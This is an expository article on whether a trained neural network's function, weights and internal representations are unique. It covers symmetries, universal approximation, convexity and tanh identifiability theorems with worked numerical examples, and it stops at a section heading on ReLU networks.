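# Universal approximation and uniqueness: how symmetry and convexity constraints make a network's internal representations identifiable

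## What could be unique about a trained network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a single number that measures the mismatch between the network's outputs and the desired outputs. The universal approximation theorems show that networks of quite simple design can approximate any continuous function on a bounded closed region as closely as desired. They don't establish how many different networks approximate a given function equally well, or whether those networks work the same way internally.

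Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence is consistent with only one value for it. Almost nothing inside a neural network is identifiable in this strict sense, mostly because networks have symmetries, which are internal changes that don't affect their outputs. Adding constraints makes a good deal of the network identifiable in a weaker sense, and several of the most useful constraints involve convexity.

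### The parts of a network

In a feedforward network, signals pass in one direction, from input to output. The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each hidden unit, or neuron, multiplies every input number by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant (its bias) and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ, the activation. The output is a weighted sum of what the hidden units produce. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write the case with one hidden layer of n units as

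f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ).

A common activation is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), σ(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Another is tanh, an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. Deeper networks feed the output of each hidden layer into the next.

Any hidden layer divides such a network into two parts. The first computes a vector of hidden activities h(x), the internal representation. The second, the readout c, maps that vector to the output, so f(x) = c(h(x)).

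A network with two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of a number x exactly. The first unit computes ReLU(x), the second computes ReLU(−x), and the readout adds them. An input of 3 gives the representation (3, 0) and the output 3. An input of −2 gives the representation (0, 2) and the output 2.

### Function, weights, representation, latent variables

The first candidate for uniqueness is the function the network computes, but training examples alone may not determine it. Theiss and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Training from random starting weights reached six distinct solutions, which fell into two families. The two families compute different functions that agree on the four cases that define XOR but differ elsewhere.

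Knowing a network's output for every possible input does not determine its weights. Exchanging the two units of the absolute-value network, along with their connections, reorders the weights but leaves the function unchanged. A layer of d units has d! such orderings, which for ten units is 3,628,800. ReLU adds a continuous freedom. Because ½·ReLU(2x) = ReLU(x), doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its readout weight gives the same function. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one free positive factor per hidden unit and notes that this rescaling fails for tanh. But tanh has a smaller freedom, which Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) list among many others in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of a unit's incoming weights and bias, and of its outgoing weights,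 also gives the same function.

Knowing the exact weights would fix the representation, since h is computed from them, but knowing them only up to such rescaling does not. Doubling the incoming weights of the first absolute-value unit moves the representation of 3 from (3, 0) to (6, 0) and leaves that of −2 unchanged. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives a more drastic example. One can append an extra coordinate q(x) to any network's hidden vector and give it a readout weight of zero, which leaves the outputs exactly the same. An animal classifier could carry the brightness of the background in this coordinate. A probe (a small separate model that reads some property off the hidden activities) would then find background brightness, and a researcher might conclude that the classifier uses it.

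The representation of the data does not determine the weights either. For example, if the two coordinates of every input are equal, a unit that applies a weight only to the first coordinate has the same activity on all the data as a unit that applies the same weight only to the second.

The last candidate lies outside the network. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ask the reader to imagine that a "renderer" made each image in a collection from a few ingredients: for a photo of a red car, the object class "car", the colour "red", and values for the position. These ingredients are latent variables, unobserved quantities from which a model assumes the data were generated. One might hope that a trained network recovers them. Let the latents be a horizontal position u₁ and a vertical position u₂, and let training produce, every single time, the representation

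h = ((u₁ + u₂)/√2, (u₁ − u₂)/√2).

The function, weights and representation are now all determined, yet neither hidden unit tracks either latent. The hidden units together still contain all the information about the latents. For example, (h₁ + h₂)/√2 gives u₁, but one has to know to take this combination. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats decoding a feature's value from the activities and identifying the feature's direction as separate levels of claim, and the first may be possible without the second.

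### Identifiable up to what

*Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) quotes the textbook definition, under which a parameter is identifiable if distinct values of it always give distinct probability distributions. A network's weights do not meet this definition, as Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) note in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, because swapping two neurons changes the weights but not the distribution. The usual solution is a weaker definition, in which a representation is identifiable up to a set of transformations if any two solutions that fit the stated evidence equally well differ only by a transformation in that set. Such a claim means little unless it specifies both the evidence and the set. If the set is very large, the claim may be true but useless; *ICE-BeeM* (2020) notes that the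 class of equivalent answers has to be narrow enough to support meaningful conclusions.

We can then assert a property of a network exactly when every network in the class shares it. For the case where the evidence is the function f, Sevetlidis proves that a property of h is identifiable from f if and only if it takes the same value in every admissible pair (h, c) with c(h(x)) = f(x).

Most of the sets in use are sets of symmetries. A symmetry is a transformation that leaves the quantity of interest unchanged. An equilateral triangle, the example Zhao and colleagues use, has six symmetries: turns by 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and three reflections. A rotation is multiplication by an orthogonal matrix, which is a matrix R with RᵀR = I. It preserves all lengths and angles. For example, turning the plane by 90 degrees sends (3, 4) to (−4, 3), and both have length 5. Reflections also satisfy RᵀR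 = I, so "rotation" includes them here unless stated otherwise. Swapping two coordinates, which sends (3, 4) to (4, 3), is a reflection in the diagonal, so reordering neurons is a rotation in this sense.

A function, loss or distribution is rotationally invariant if rotations leave it unchanged. The sum of squares x₁² + x₂² is rotationally invariant, but the sum of absolute values |x₁| + |x₂| is not, because it rises from 1 at the point (1, 0) to about 1.41 when you rotate that point by 45 degrees. A round cloud of points centred on the origin is a rotationally invariant distribution, unlike a square one.

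The usual sets, from loose to tight, look like this for a layer of two units:

| Set of transformations | Example of what (h₁, h₂) may become | What the evidence still fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | (h₁, h₂ + h₁³) | Which inputs share a representation |
| Invertible linear maps | (h₁ + h₂, h₂) | What a linear decoder can read off |
| Rotations | ((h₁ + h₂)/√2, (h₁ − h₂)/√2) | All lengths, distances and angles |
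| Reorderings with rescaling | (5h₂, 2h₁) | What each neuron responds to, except for its scale and position in the list |
| Reorderings alone | (h₂, h₁) | Everything except the numbering |

The groups in the table do not form a single nested sequence. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) sets out how they contain one another. Linear maps include both rotations and rescalings, and rotations include reorderings. But stretching one axis changes lengths, which no rotation does, so neither rotations nor reorderings with rescaling contain the other. Rotations are higher in the table because they change what a neuron means more than rescaling does. A rotation can mix all the neurons in a layer, whereas rescaling only changes each neuron's unit of measurement. Rotations also have far more free parameters in a wide layer. With 100 hidden units, a rotation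 has 4,950 and a rescaling 100, while a linear map has 10,000.

Knowing a representation up to rotation is equivalent to knowing its representational similarity matrix Q, which contains the dot product of the hidden vectors for each pair of inputs. This is because rotations don't change Q, and two representations of equal width with the same Q always differ by a rotation.

Roeder and colleagues derive a result on the linear rung for models in which the probability of an answer y is proportional to exp(h(x)·g(y)), where g(y) is a learned vector for that answer. Many classifiers and language models, including GPT-2, have this form. Suppose two trained models give identical probabilities for every input and answer. For any two answers, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is (g(y₁) − g(y₂))·h(x), so this quantity must be equal in both models. With M hidden units, M such equations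 whose difference vectors are linearly independent in each model are enough to show that h′(x) = A·h(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every input. For a classifier, this requires at least M + 1 classes. The independence condition also rules out the ignored coordinate in Sevetlidis's construction, because every difference vector there has a zero in that coordinate and the equations can't be solved.

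Linear identifiability is still fairly weak. Klabunde and colleagues report an objection by Kornblith and others that all full-rank representations count as linearly equivalent when a layer has more units than there are inputs to compare.

### Agreement between runs, agreement with the truth

People use "identifiable" in two senses, which Nelson and colleagues call statistical and structural identifiability. Statistical identifiability means that any two solutions that minimise the expected loss have the same representation, up to the chosen set of transformations. Structural identifiability means that the representation of every such solution matches the true latent variables, again up to the chosen set. Both definitions can allow a small error ε. Both also assume perfect optimisation on unlimited data, so experiments are needed to show how closely actual training runs agree.

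Training runs can agree with each other without recovering the truth. For example, suppose several people fit a straight line by least squares to data that follow a curve. Given enough data, they all get the same slope, so the slope is statistically identifiable, but none of them has recovered the curve. Similarly, the network that always mixes u₁ and u₂ has not recovered the latents if only reorderings and rescalings are allowed, though it has if rotations are allowed too. Agreement with the truth implies agreement between runs, since two representations that match the same thing must match each other. The reverse inference needs assumptions about how the data were generated, which are much harder to check than assumptions about the network.

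Interpretability research, which tries to explain what a network does by looking inside it, depends on how far the network's internal representations are unique. Someone who labels a hidden unit "edge detector" assumes that the unit is not an arbitrary choice among equivalent alternatives. That assumption is false in a network with no activation function, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, explain that one can rotate the hidden layer and let the next layer undo the rotation, so a single neuron could stand for anything. ReLU removes most of that freedom, since it acts on each coordinate separately and its outputs are never negative, but other freedoms remain. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, enumerated candidate explanations for a network with two hidden layers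 of three units that computes XOR, and found many incompatible ones that passed the field's own tests perfectly. They also consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts behaviour and lets one control it. Such an explanation may be enough for some purposes, but it gives up the claim to have found *the* mechanism. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to state which alternatives their evidence cannot tell apart.

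### Convexity, and why it competes with symmetry

A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points. A filled disc is convex, but a ring is not, because a segment between two of its points can cross the hole. The activities of two ReLU units always lie in the quadrant where both coordinates are zero or more, which is also convex. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them. The hull of (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the filled triangle with those corners, and adding (0.2, 0.2) doesn't change it because that point is already inside.

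A function is convex if it never rises above its chords: for any two points x and y and any t between 0 and 1,

f(tx + (1 − t)y) ≤ t·f(x) + (1 − t)·f(y).

A function is strictly convex if its graph lies strictly below every chord between the chord's end points. The bowl x₁² + x₂² is strictly convex and has one minimum, at the origin. The trough (x₁ + x₂)² is convex but not strictly convex, and every point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 is a minimum. A strictly convex function has at most one minimum, because if there were two, the function would be lower at their midpoint than at either of them.

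If the loss were strictly convex in the weights, it would have at most one minimum, but all the hidden units would be identical at that minimum. A symmetry of the loss maps every minimum to a minimum, so if there is only one, every symmetry must leave it unchanged. Reordering the hidden units is always a symmetry, and a minimum can be unchanged by every reordering only if the hidden units are all identical.

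The smallest example is a network with two weights, f(x) = a·w·x, trained to return its input with loss (aw − 1)². Every pair with aw = 1 is a perfect solution, including (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their midpoint, (0, 0), gives a network that always outputs zero and has a loss of 1, so the loss is not convex in a and w. The same network can be described by the product p = aw, which doesn't change when both weights flip sign, or when one is multiplied by a nonzero constant and the other is divided by it. The loss then becomes (p − 1)², which is strictly convex and has its only minimum at p = 1. The trained function is therefore unique, but a and w can still be any pair whose product is 1.

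## What universal approximation theorems prove and leave open

The two-weight network f(x) = a·w·x can match its target exactly, but most networks can only approximate theirs. With almost any activation, networks with a single hidden layer can approximate a target as closely as desired, a property called universal approximation. The proofs allow many different networks to approximate the same target.

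### The classical theorem

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved universal approximation for networks with one hidden layer and any continuous sigmoidal activation, meaning one that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. The proof covers inputs in the unit cube, where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. Kurt Hornik's 1991 theorem covers every activation that is continuous, bounded and not constant, so it does not apply directly to ReLU, which is unbounded. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, generalised Hornik's theorem and found exactly which activations work. They proved that a continuous activation works if and only if it is not a polynomial, which includes ReLU.

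Let σ be continuous and not a polynomial. For every bounded closed region K, every continuous function f on K and every ε > 0, there exist a number n and weights aᵢ, wᵢ, bᵢ such that

|f(x) − (a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₙσ(wₙ·x + bₙ))| < ε for every x in K.

If σ is a polynomial, this is false.

The activation comes first in the order of quantifiers, so one can choose it without knowing the target. The number of units and the weights come last, so they may depend on the target, the region K and the error ε. If you halve ε, a suitable network still exists, but it may have a different size and share no weights with the previous one. The error bound holds at every input in K, not just on average.

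Polynomial activations fail because adding shifted and stretched copies of a polynomial never raises its degree. With σ(z) = z², every one-layer network computes a quadratic, however wide it is, and every quadratic misses |x| by at least 1/8 somewhere on the interval from −1 to 1. The biases matter too. Leshno and colleagues give the example of sine units without biases, which can't approximate the cosine because every sum of them is 0 at x = 0, where the cosine is 1.

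Cybenko assumes, for contradiction, that networks cannot approximate some continuous function arbitrarily well. Standard theorems of functional analysis then imply that positive and negative mass can be distributed over the cube, not zero everywhere, so that every network integrates to zero against it. A very steep sigmoidal unit is almost a step function, equal to 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other. The positive and negative mass on each side of every plane would therefore have to cancel, and Cybenko shows that this happens only if the mass is zero everywhere, which is a contradiction. The argument proves that a good network exists but doesn't construct one.

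### Building x² out of ReLU units

For ReLU networks with one input, we can write down an approximating network explicitly. To approximate x² between 0 and 1, we can divide the interval into n equal pieces and join the points on the curve at the ends of each piece with a straight line. On a piece from p to q, the line lies above the curve by (x − p)(q − x). This gap is largest in the middle, where it equals (1/(2n))² = 1/(4n²).

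To compute the joined-up lines, use one ReLU unit for each change of slope. The line on the first piece has slope 1/n, and the slope rises by 2/n at every division point. With five pieces the network is

A(x) = 0.2·ReLU(x) + 0.4·[ReLU(x − 0.2) + ReLU(x − 0.4) + ReLU(x − 0.6) + ReLU(x − 0.8)].

At x = 0.5 it gives 0.1 + 0.4·(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.26, while the true value is 0.25. The largest error in the interval is 1/(4·25) = 0.01. Ten pieces would reduce it to 0.0025.

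The same method works for any continuous function on a closed interval. Such a function is uniformly continuous, so if the pieces are short enough, the function varies by less than ε on each one and the lines stay within ε of it.

Functions of several inputs reduce to this case. Hutter, in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, describes the step through ridge functions, which vary in only one direction. Multiplication, for example, is a combination of two ridge functions:

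xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)².

Two copies of a squaring network, one fed with x + y and the other with x − y, can multiply x and y because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. Sums of ridge functions can approximate any continuous function of several variables, and a one-input network can approximate each ridge function.

### Size, training and other inputs

The theorem gives no useful bound on the network's size. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) constructs an approximation from step units and shows that about ρ/ε of them are enough to approximate a function of one variable to within ε if its slope never exceeds ρ. With d variables, the same construction needs a grid over a d-dimensional unit cube. If the grid cells must have side 0.1, there are 10 cells in one dimension and 10 billion in ten.

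Better guarantees need extra conditions on the target. Barron (1993) proved in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* that n sigmoidal units achieve an integrated squared error of order 1/n if the target's Fourier transform has a bounded first moment, which roughly means that the function has little high-frequency content. That rate does not depend on the number of inputs, though the constant in front of it depends on the function. According to *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), deeper networks can often match the accuracy of shallower ones with far fewer parameters.

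The theorem also does not provide a way to find the weights. Constructing A required knowing x² at every division point, whereas training provides only a limited set of examples. Leshno and colleagues explicitly set learning aside and ask what a network could compute if one were free to choose every weight.

The theorems also don't constrain a network's behaviour outside K. At x = 2, network A gives 2.8 instead of 4, and at x = −1 it gives 0 instead of 1. Even inside K, close values don't imply close slopes. On its first piece, A has a constant slope of 0.2, while the slope of x² rises from 0 to 0.4.

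### Why density works against uniqueness

Universal approximation means that the functions networks compute are dense among the continuous functions, as the fractions are dense among the real numbers. Some fraction lies within any distance of √2, so infinitely many do. Likewise, infinitely many network functions lie within any distance ε of a continuous target. If one network is within ε/2 of the target, adding any constant smaller than ε/2 to its output gives another function within ε. Many different networks compute each of these functions, since reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its output.

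Functions inside the margin can also have quite different shapes. By the theorem, networks can approximate every continuous function that lies inside it, including x² + 0.015·sin(1000x). This function stays within 0.015 of x², but it ripples about 159 times between 0 and 1, with slopes ranging from about −15 to 17. A network that approximates it to within 0.004 is therefore within 0.02 of x².

A second five-unit network shows that such differences don't depend on adding ripples. Join four equal pieces instead of five, and build the lines from right to left:

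B(x) = ReLU(0·x + 1) − 1.75·ReLU(1 − x) + 0.5·[ReLU(0.75 − x) + ReLU(0.5 − x) + ReLU(0.25 − x)].

Its largest error on the interval is 1/64, or about 0.016, so both networks are within 0.02 of x² there. Their hidden activities are very different, and so are their outputs outside the interval.

| Input x | x² | Output of A | Output of B | Hidden activities of A | Hidden activities of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
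| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.025 | (0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0.9, 0.65, 0.4, 0.15) |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.825 | (0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1) | (1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 | 1 | (2, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

The units in A measure how far the input is above a series of thresholds, while all but one of the units in B measure how far it is below a threshold. No rotation turns one representation into the other, because the squared length of the hidden vector at x = 0.1 is 0.01 in A and about 2.4 in B. Requiring the learned function to be convex on the interval would rule out the ripples, but not A or B.

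As the error shrinks to zero, the functions computed by the networks converge to a unique limit, x², but no ReLU network computes x². ReLU networks compute exactly the piecewise linear functions with finitely many pieces, a well-known fact that *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) takes as its starting point. With n pieces the error can't fall below 1/(8n²), so a sequence of one-layer networks approaching x² must keep adding units. The sequence therefore has no final network whose internal representation could be examined.

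### The best network of a fixed size may not exist

In practice, people fix a network's size before training it. The best approximation to a target is then the function closest to it among all those that networks of that size can compute. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) prove in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* that some targets have no best approximation.

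The simplest case uses a single tanh unit to approximate f(x) = x between −1 and 1. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so the network (1/h)·tanh(hx) approaches x as h shrinks. With h = 0.1, the output weight is 10 and the largest error is about 0.0033. With h = 0.01, the output weight is 100 and the largest error is about 0.000033. The error can be made as small as you like but never zero. A tanh network that equalled x on an interval would equal x on the whole line, because tanh is analytic and an analytic function is determined everywhere by its values on any interval. That is impossible because the outputs of a tanh network are bounded. So there is no best network, since another with a larger output weight always has a smaller error.

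Petersen and colleagues prove that when a target function has no best approximation by networks of a given size, the weights grow without bound as the networks approach the smallest possible error. Similarly, if training data follow such a function, the weights of networks with near-optimal squared-error loss grow without bound as the number of examples increases. Limiting the size of the weights ensures that a best network exists, but not that it is unique.

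ReLU is a partial exception. When error is measured at the worst input, ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a fixed size can compute every function they can approximate arbitrarily closely. Petersen and colleagues conjecture that this also holds for deeper ReLU networks. This result fails for average error. Two ReLU units can form a ramp from 0 to 1 of width h, which approaches a step as h goes to zero. The ramp's integrated squared error is h/3, and its output weights are ±1/h. ReLU networks compute only continuous functions, so none equals the step, and again there is no best network.

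They also show that two networks can compute nearly the same function even when every choice of weights that computes one is far from every choice that computes the other. For example, a function that is zero except for a spike of height 0.01, which rises over a distance of 0.0001, is everywhere within 0.01 of zero. A network with all its weights at zero computes zero exactly. But the spike has a slope of 100, and a small network can't produce a slope that steep without large weights. Making the spike lower and steeper brings the functions closer together while pushing the weights further apart.

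### Nearest points and convex sets

Even when a best approximation exists, it may not be unique. Uniqueness depends on convexity. Suppose a point outside a closed convex set in Euclidean space had two nearest points in the set, both at distance r. Their midpoint would also belong to the set, because the set is convex. But the two points lie on a sphere of radius r around the outside point, so their midpoint would lie inside the sphere, closer than r. This contradicts the assumption that r is the shortest distance, so the nearest point is unique.

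The converse is also true in finite-dimensional Euclidean space. Bunt and Motzkin proved in the 1930s that if every point has exactly one nearest point in a closed set, the set is convex. A circle without its interior, for example, isn't convex, and its centre is equally far from every point on it.

The networks A and B show that the functions computable with five ReLU units don't form a convex set. Between 0 and 1, A has kinks at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and B has kinks at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Their average has all seven kinks, but a network with five ReLU units can have at most five.

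Petersen and colleagues prove that the functions computed by networks of a fixed design can form a convex set only if the activation is a polynomial, given a mild smoothness condition (local Lipschitz continuity) that all the usual activations satisfy. This is because multiplying a network's readout weights by a constant multiplies its function by the same constant. If the set were also convex, it would contain the average of any two of its functions, and therefore their sum, which is twice the average. A network of the same design could then compute the sum of any number of these functions. For a non-polynomial activation, these sums would include infinitely many linearly independent functions, which is more than a fixed number of weights can describe.

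Leshno and colleagues proved that networks of growing width can approximate any continuous function on a compact set exactly when their activation is non-polynomial. A non-polynomial activation also prevents networks of any fixed size from forming a convex set.

Petersen and colleagues prove that, for the usual activations, no fixed tolerance is large enough to cover the failure of convexity. If the average of two computable functions is at distance 0.001 from the nearest computable function, multiplying everything by 1,000 makes the distance 1.

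A network with one ReLU unit, f(x) = a·ReLU(wx + b), shows what this does to training. Let the inputs be −1, 0 and 1, with desired outputs 1, −2 and 1. The network's three outputs form a point in three-dimensional space, and the sum of squared errors is the squared distance from that point to (1, −2, 1). The smallest sum one unit can reach is 5, which it gets by outputting either (0, 0, 1) or (1, 0, 0), for example with ReLU(x) or ReLU(−x) respectively. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0, 0.5), has a smaller error of 4.5, but a single ReLU unit can't produce it.

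The best network can also change abruptly with the data. Raising the last desired output from 1 to 1.01 makes (0, 0, 1.01) the only best answer, while raising the first instead makes (1.01, 0, 0) the only best answer. A one per cent change in one label therefore determines whether the unit is active on positive or negative inputs. Earlier work by Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt, which Petersen and colleagues review, established both effects for networks with one hidden layer. With step activations, best approximations exist but need not be unique. Even where a best approximation always exists, it cannot be chosen so that it varies continuously with the target.

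Adding hidden units removes the ambiguity on the training data. Hutter notes that T hidden units can match any T data points exactly, so three units can produce every possible triple of outputs in the example. The set of all triples is convex, and the unique best choice is the triple of desired outputs. But the network's outputs between and beyond the three inputs are now ambiguous, as they were for XOR.

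### Common misreadings

The result about tolerances has an exception for designs of fixed size that can already approximate every continuous function. Ismailov (2024), in *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, shows that whether such a design exists depends on the activation and the number of inputs. People often take the theorem to mean that greater accuracy always requires more neurons, which would rule out such designs.

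For functions of one variable, a single hidden neuron can be enough. Ismailov constructs a smooth activation σ by listing all the polynomials with rational coefficients and placing their graphs along the line, with smooth connections between them. The first polynomial occupies the interval from 1 to 2, the second the interval from 3 to 4, and so on. If x² is the seventh on the list, then σ(x + 13) equals x² for x between 0 and 1. Some polynomial on the list lies within any given ε of any continuous function on that interval, so approximating the function only requires choosing the bias. For functions of d variables with d at least 2, one hidden layer with a fixed number of neurons is not enough, whatever continuous activation it uses. But with two hidden layers and another specially built activation, 3d + 2 neurons are enough for any accuracy, which means 32 neurons for a function of ten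 variables.

These activations are mathematical curiosities, and the usual advice is right for ReLU, because approximating x² more closely takes more linear pieces. But the one-neuron network shows that even a single adjustable number may not have a unique solution. For any given error margin, infinitely many values of that number work, because infinitely many polynomials on the list lie within that margin of the target.

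Ismailov also corrects misreadings of the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, which people often cite alongside universal approximation. By this theorem, every continuous function on the d-dimensional unit cube, with d at least 2, is exactly equal to

f(x₁, …, x_d) = Φ₁(φ₁₁(x₁) + … + φ₁d(x_d)) + … + Φ₂d₊₁(φ₂d₊₁,₁(x₁) + … + φ₂d₊₁,d(x_d)).

The inner functions φ are the same for every f, while the outer functions Φ depend on f. The original theorem covers only continuous functions, which excludes division, for example. Ismailov's later theorem implies that any operation on several numbers reduces to addition and functions of one variable, though some authors draw this conclusion from the original theorem.

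Another common error is to state the original theorem for any bounded region. The region must also be closed, because a function on an open cube may have no continuous extension to the boundary. For example, 1/(x₁x₂x₃) has no such extension because it grows without limit near the faces where a coordinate is zero. Ismailov mistakenly gives the product x₁x₂x₃ as an example, but this product does extend continuously to the boundary.

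The theorem also doesn't describe ordinary networks, which have a fixed activation and adjustable weights, because its outer functions change with the target. The representation is exact but not unique, since adding 1 to Φ₁ and subtracting 1 from Φ₂ leaves the sum unchanged.

### Equivalent networks in experiments

In *Functional Equivalence and Geometric Diversity in Neural Network Approximations*, Anuragine and Jagadeesan (2026) studied whether such different solutions turn up in practice or only in constructions. They examined single-layer and multilayer networks that approximate a few elementary mathematical functions, using data with and without noise. They found large classes of networks whose functions were indistinguishable but whose geometric properties differed.

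Anuragine and Jagadeesan mainly use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Each eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves as the weights move in a particular direction, so when an eigenvalue is near zero, the weights can change in that direction with little effect on the loss. Researchers call a model sloppy when its eigenvalues spread over a very wide range, with many close to zero. Anuragine and Jagadeesan also computed the effective rank, which estimates how many directions matter, and found that it was consistently low. They propose choosing among equivalent networks based on which have fewer parameters, are easier to estimate and run more efficiently.

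Sloppiness also occurs outside small approximation problems. *Optimization principles, revisited* (2026) reports it in models of fly embryos and crab neurons, in a recurrent linear network and in deep networks that classify images. In a sloppy system, very different parameter values can perform almost optimally. But a flat direction does not prove that part of the system is superfluous. According to the same paper, flat directions in genetic networks don't imply that a smaller equivalent network exists.

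The Hessian's eigenvalues depend on the weights as well as the function they compute. For the two-weight network with loss (aw − 1)², the Hessian at a = w = 1 has eigenvalues 4 and 0. At a = 2 and w = ½ the function is the same, but the eigenvalues are 8.5 and 0. *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2026) shows more generally that, in ReLU networks, rescaling a hidden unit can change the eigenvalues of a Hessian that measures changes in behaviour, but never how many are nonzero. Some of the geometric differences between equivalent networks may therefore come from the scale of their weights.

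In another respect, the Hessian understates the variety of solutions, because it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of one. Networks A and B approximate x² with units that switch on in opposite directions, and we cannot infer from the curvature of the loss around A that B exists.

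## When the function determines the weights

Universal approximation allows many networks partly because they only have to match the target function approximately. Suppose instead that we know a network's function exactly, at every input, and want to recover its weights. We can't recover the order of the hidden units, because reordering them never changes the function. For tanh networks without redundant units, the only other ambiguity is in the signs of the weights. For ReLU networks, how much ambiguity remains depends on the particular weights.

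### Symmetries that come from the activation

Any identity that holds for the activation gives a way to change the weights without changing the function. The sign flips of tanh units come from tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), and the rescaling of ReLU units comes from ReLU(λz) = λ·ReLU(z) for every λ > 0. A layer of ten tanh units has 10! orderings and 2¹⁰ choices of sign, so about 3.7 billion sets of weights give the same function. A layer of ten ReLU units has the same number of orderings, and each unit can be rescaled independently by any positive factor.

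Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020), in *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, put such identities into one form. An affine symmetry of σ is a relation

α₁σ(β₁t + γ₁) + … + αₖσ(βₖt + γₖ) = constant, for every t,

that contains no shorter relation of the same kind. For example, the clipped ReLU, which is 0 up to t = 0, rises to 1 at t = 1 and then stays flat, satisfies σ(t) = ½σ(2t) + ½σ(2t − 1). At t = 0.75 the right-hand side is ½·1 + ½·0.5 = 0.75, as it should be. One can therefore replace a unit with two units, then replace one of those with two more, and continue indefinitely. With this activation, the function doesn't even determine the number of units.

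Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that the only affine symmetries of tanh are the sign flip and the trivial one, in which a term cancels a copy of itself. He concluded that if two tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant units compute the same function, they have the same number of units and differ only by reordering and sign flips. A unit is redundant if its readout weight is zero, if its incoming weights are all zero, or if it duplicates another unit up to sign.

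### Recovering a tanh network from its poles

The proof for tanh is easiest to follow with complex inputs. A tanh network's function on the real line determines its values at complex inputs too, because the function is analytic. At some complex inputs, called poles, it becomes infinite. The function tanh(z) has poles at z = iπ(k + ½) for every whole number k, so a unit a·tanh(wx + b) has poles at

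x = (−b + iπ(k + ½))/w.

The poles of a·tanh(wx + b) lie on a vertical line in the complex plane, with real part −b/w and spacing π/|w|. For tanh(2x + 1), the line is at −0.5 and the spacing is about 1.57. The pole positions therefore determine w and b, except for a joint change of sign. Each pole has residue a/w, so once w is chosen, the residue gives a.

Two units can share some poles. For example, tanh(x) and tanh(3x) both have a pole at iπ/2, and with suitable readout weights the two poles would cancel. But tanh(3x) also has a pole at iπ/6, closer to the real line than any pole of tanh(x). Among units whose poles lie on the same vertical line, the one with the largest |w| has the pole closest to the real line. Only a unit with the same |w| could cancel this pole, and such a unit would be a duplicate up to sign.

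Charles Fefferman and Scott Markel extended uniqueness to deep tanh networks in 1993, and Fefferman published a full proof the following year. A first-layer unit's activity grows without limit near each of its poles p. A second-layer unit that receives this activity applies tanh to approximately β/(x − p) + γ, where β is proportional to the weight connecting the two units. The second-layer unit has a pole wherever this expression equals iπ(k + ½) for an integer k. For large k, these poles lie about |β|/(π|k|) from p, so infinitely many of them accumulate around p. A third layer adds poles that accumulate around those. The number of levels in this pattern gives the depth of the network, and the spacing of the poles gives information about the weights.

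Fefferman's theorem requires fully connected layers. The biases must be nonzero and differ within each layer, and the ratio of two weights leaving the same unit must not equal certain fractions. If the next layer has ten units, these are all the fractions with denominators up to 10,000. Random weights satisfy the numerical conditions with probability one, but the theorem doesn't cover networks with missing connections or zero biases.

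Vlačić and Bölcskei removed these restrictions. Their theorem applies to feedforward tanh networks of any architecture, including those with missing connections or connections that skip layers. It requires only that every hidden unit can influence the output and that no two units receive the same inputs with equal or exactly opposite weights and biases. The function then determines the architecture, weights and biases, up to reordering and sign flips. The theorem does not give a procedure for finding them.

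For other activations, Vlačić and Bölcskei reduce the problem to networks that always output zero, because subtracting one network from another that computes the same function gives such a network. Similarly, in linear algebra, Ax = y has at most one solution for each y exactly when Ax = 0 has only the solution x = 0. They prove that affine symmetries explain all the ambiguity exactly when every nontrivial network that computes zero has units that an affine symmetry could remove. They verify this condition for a family of activations built from infinitely many shifted copies of tanh.

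### Why ReLU is harder

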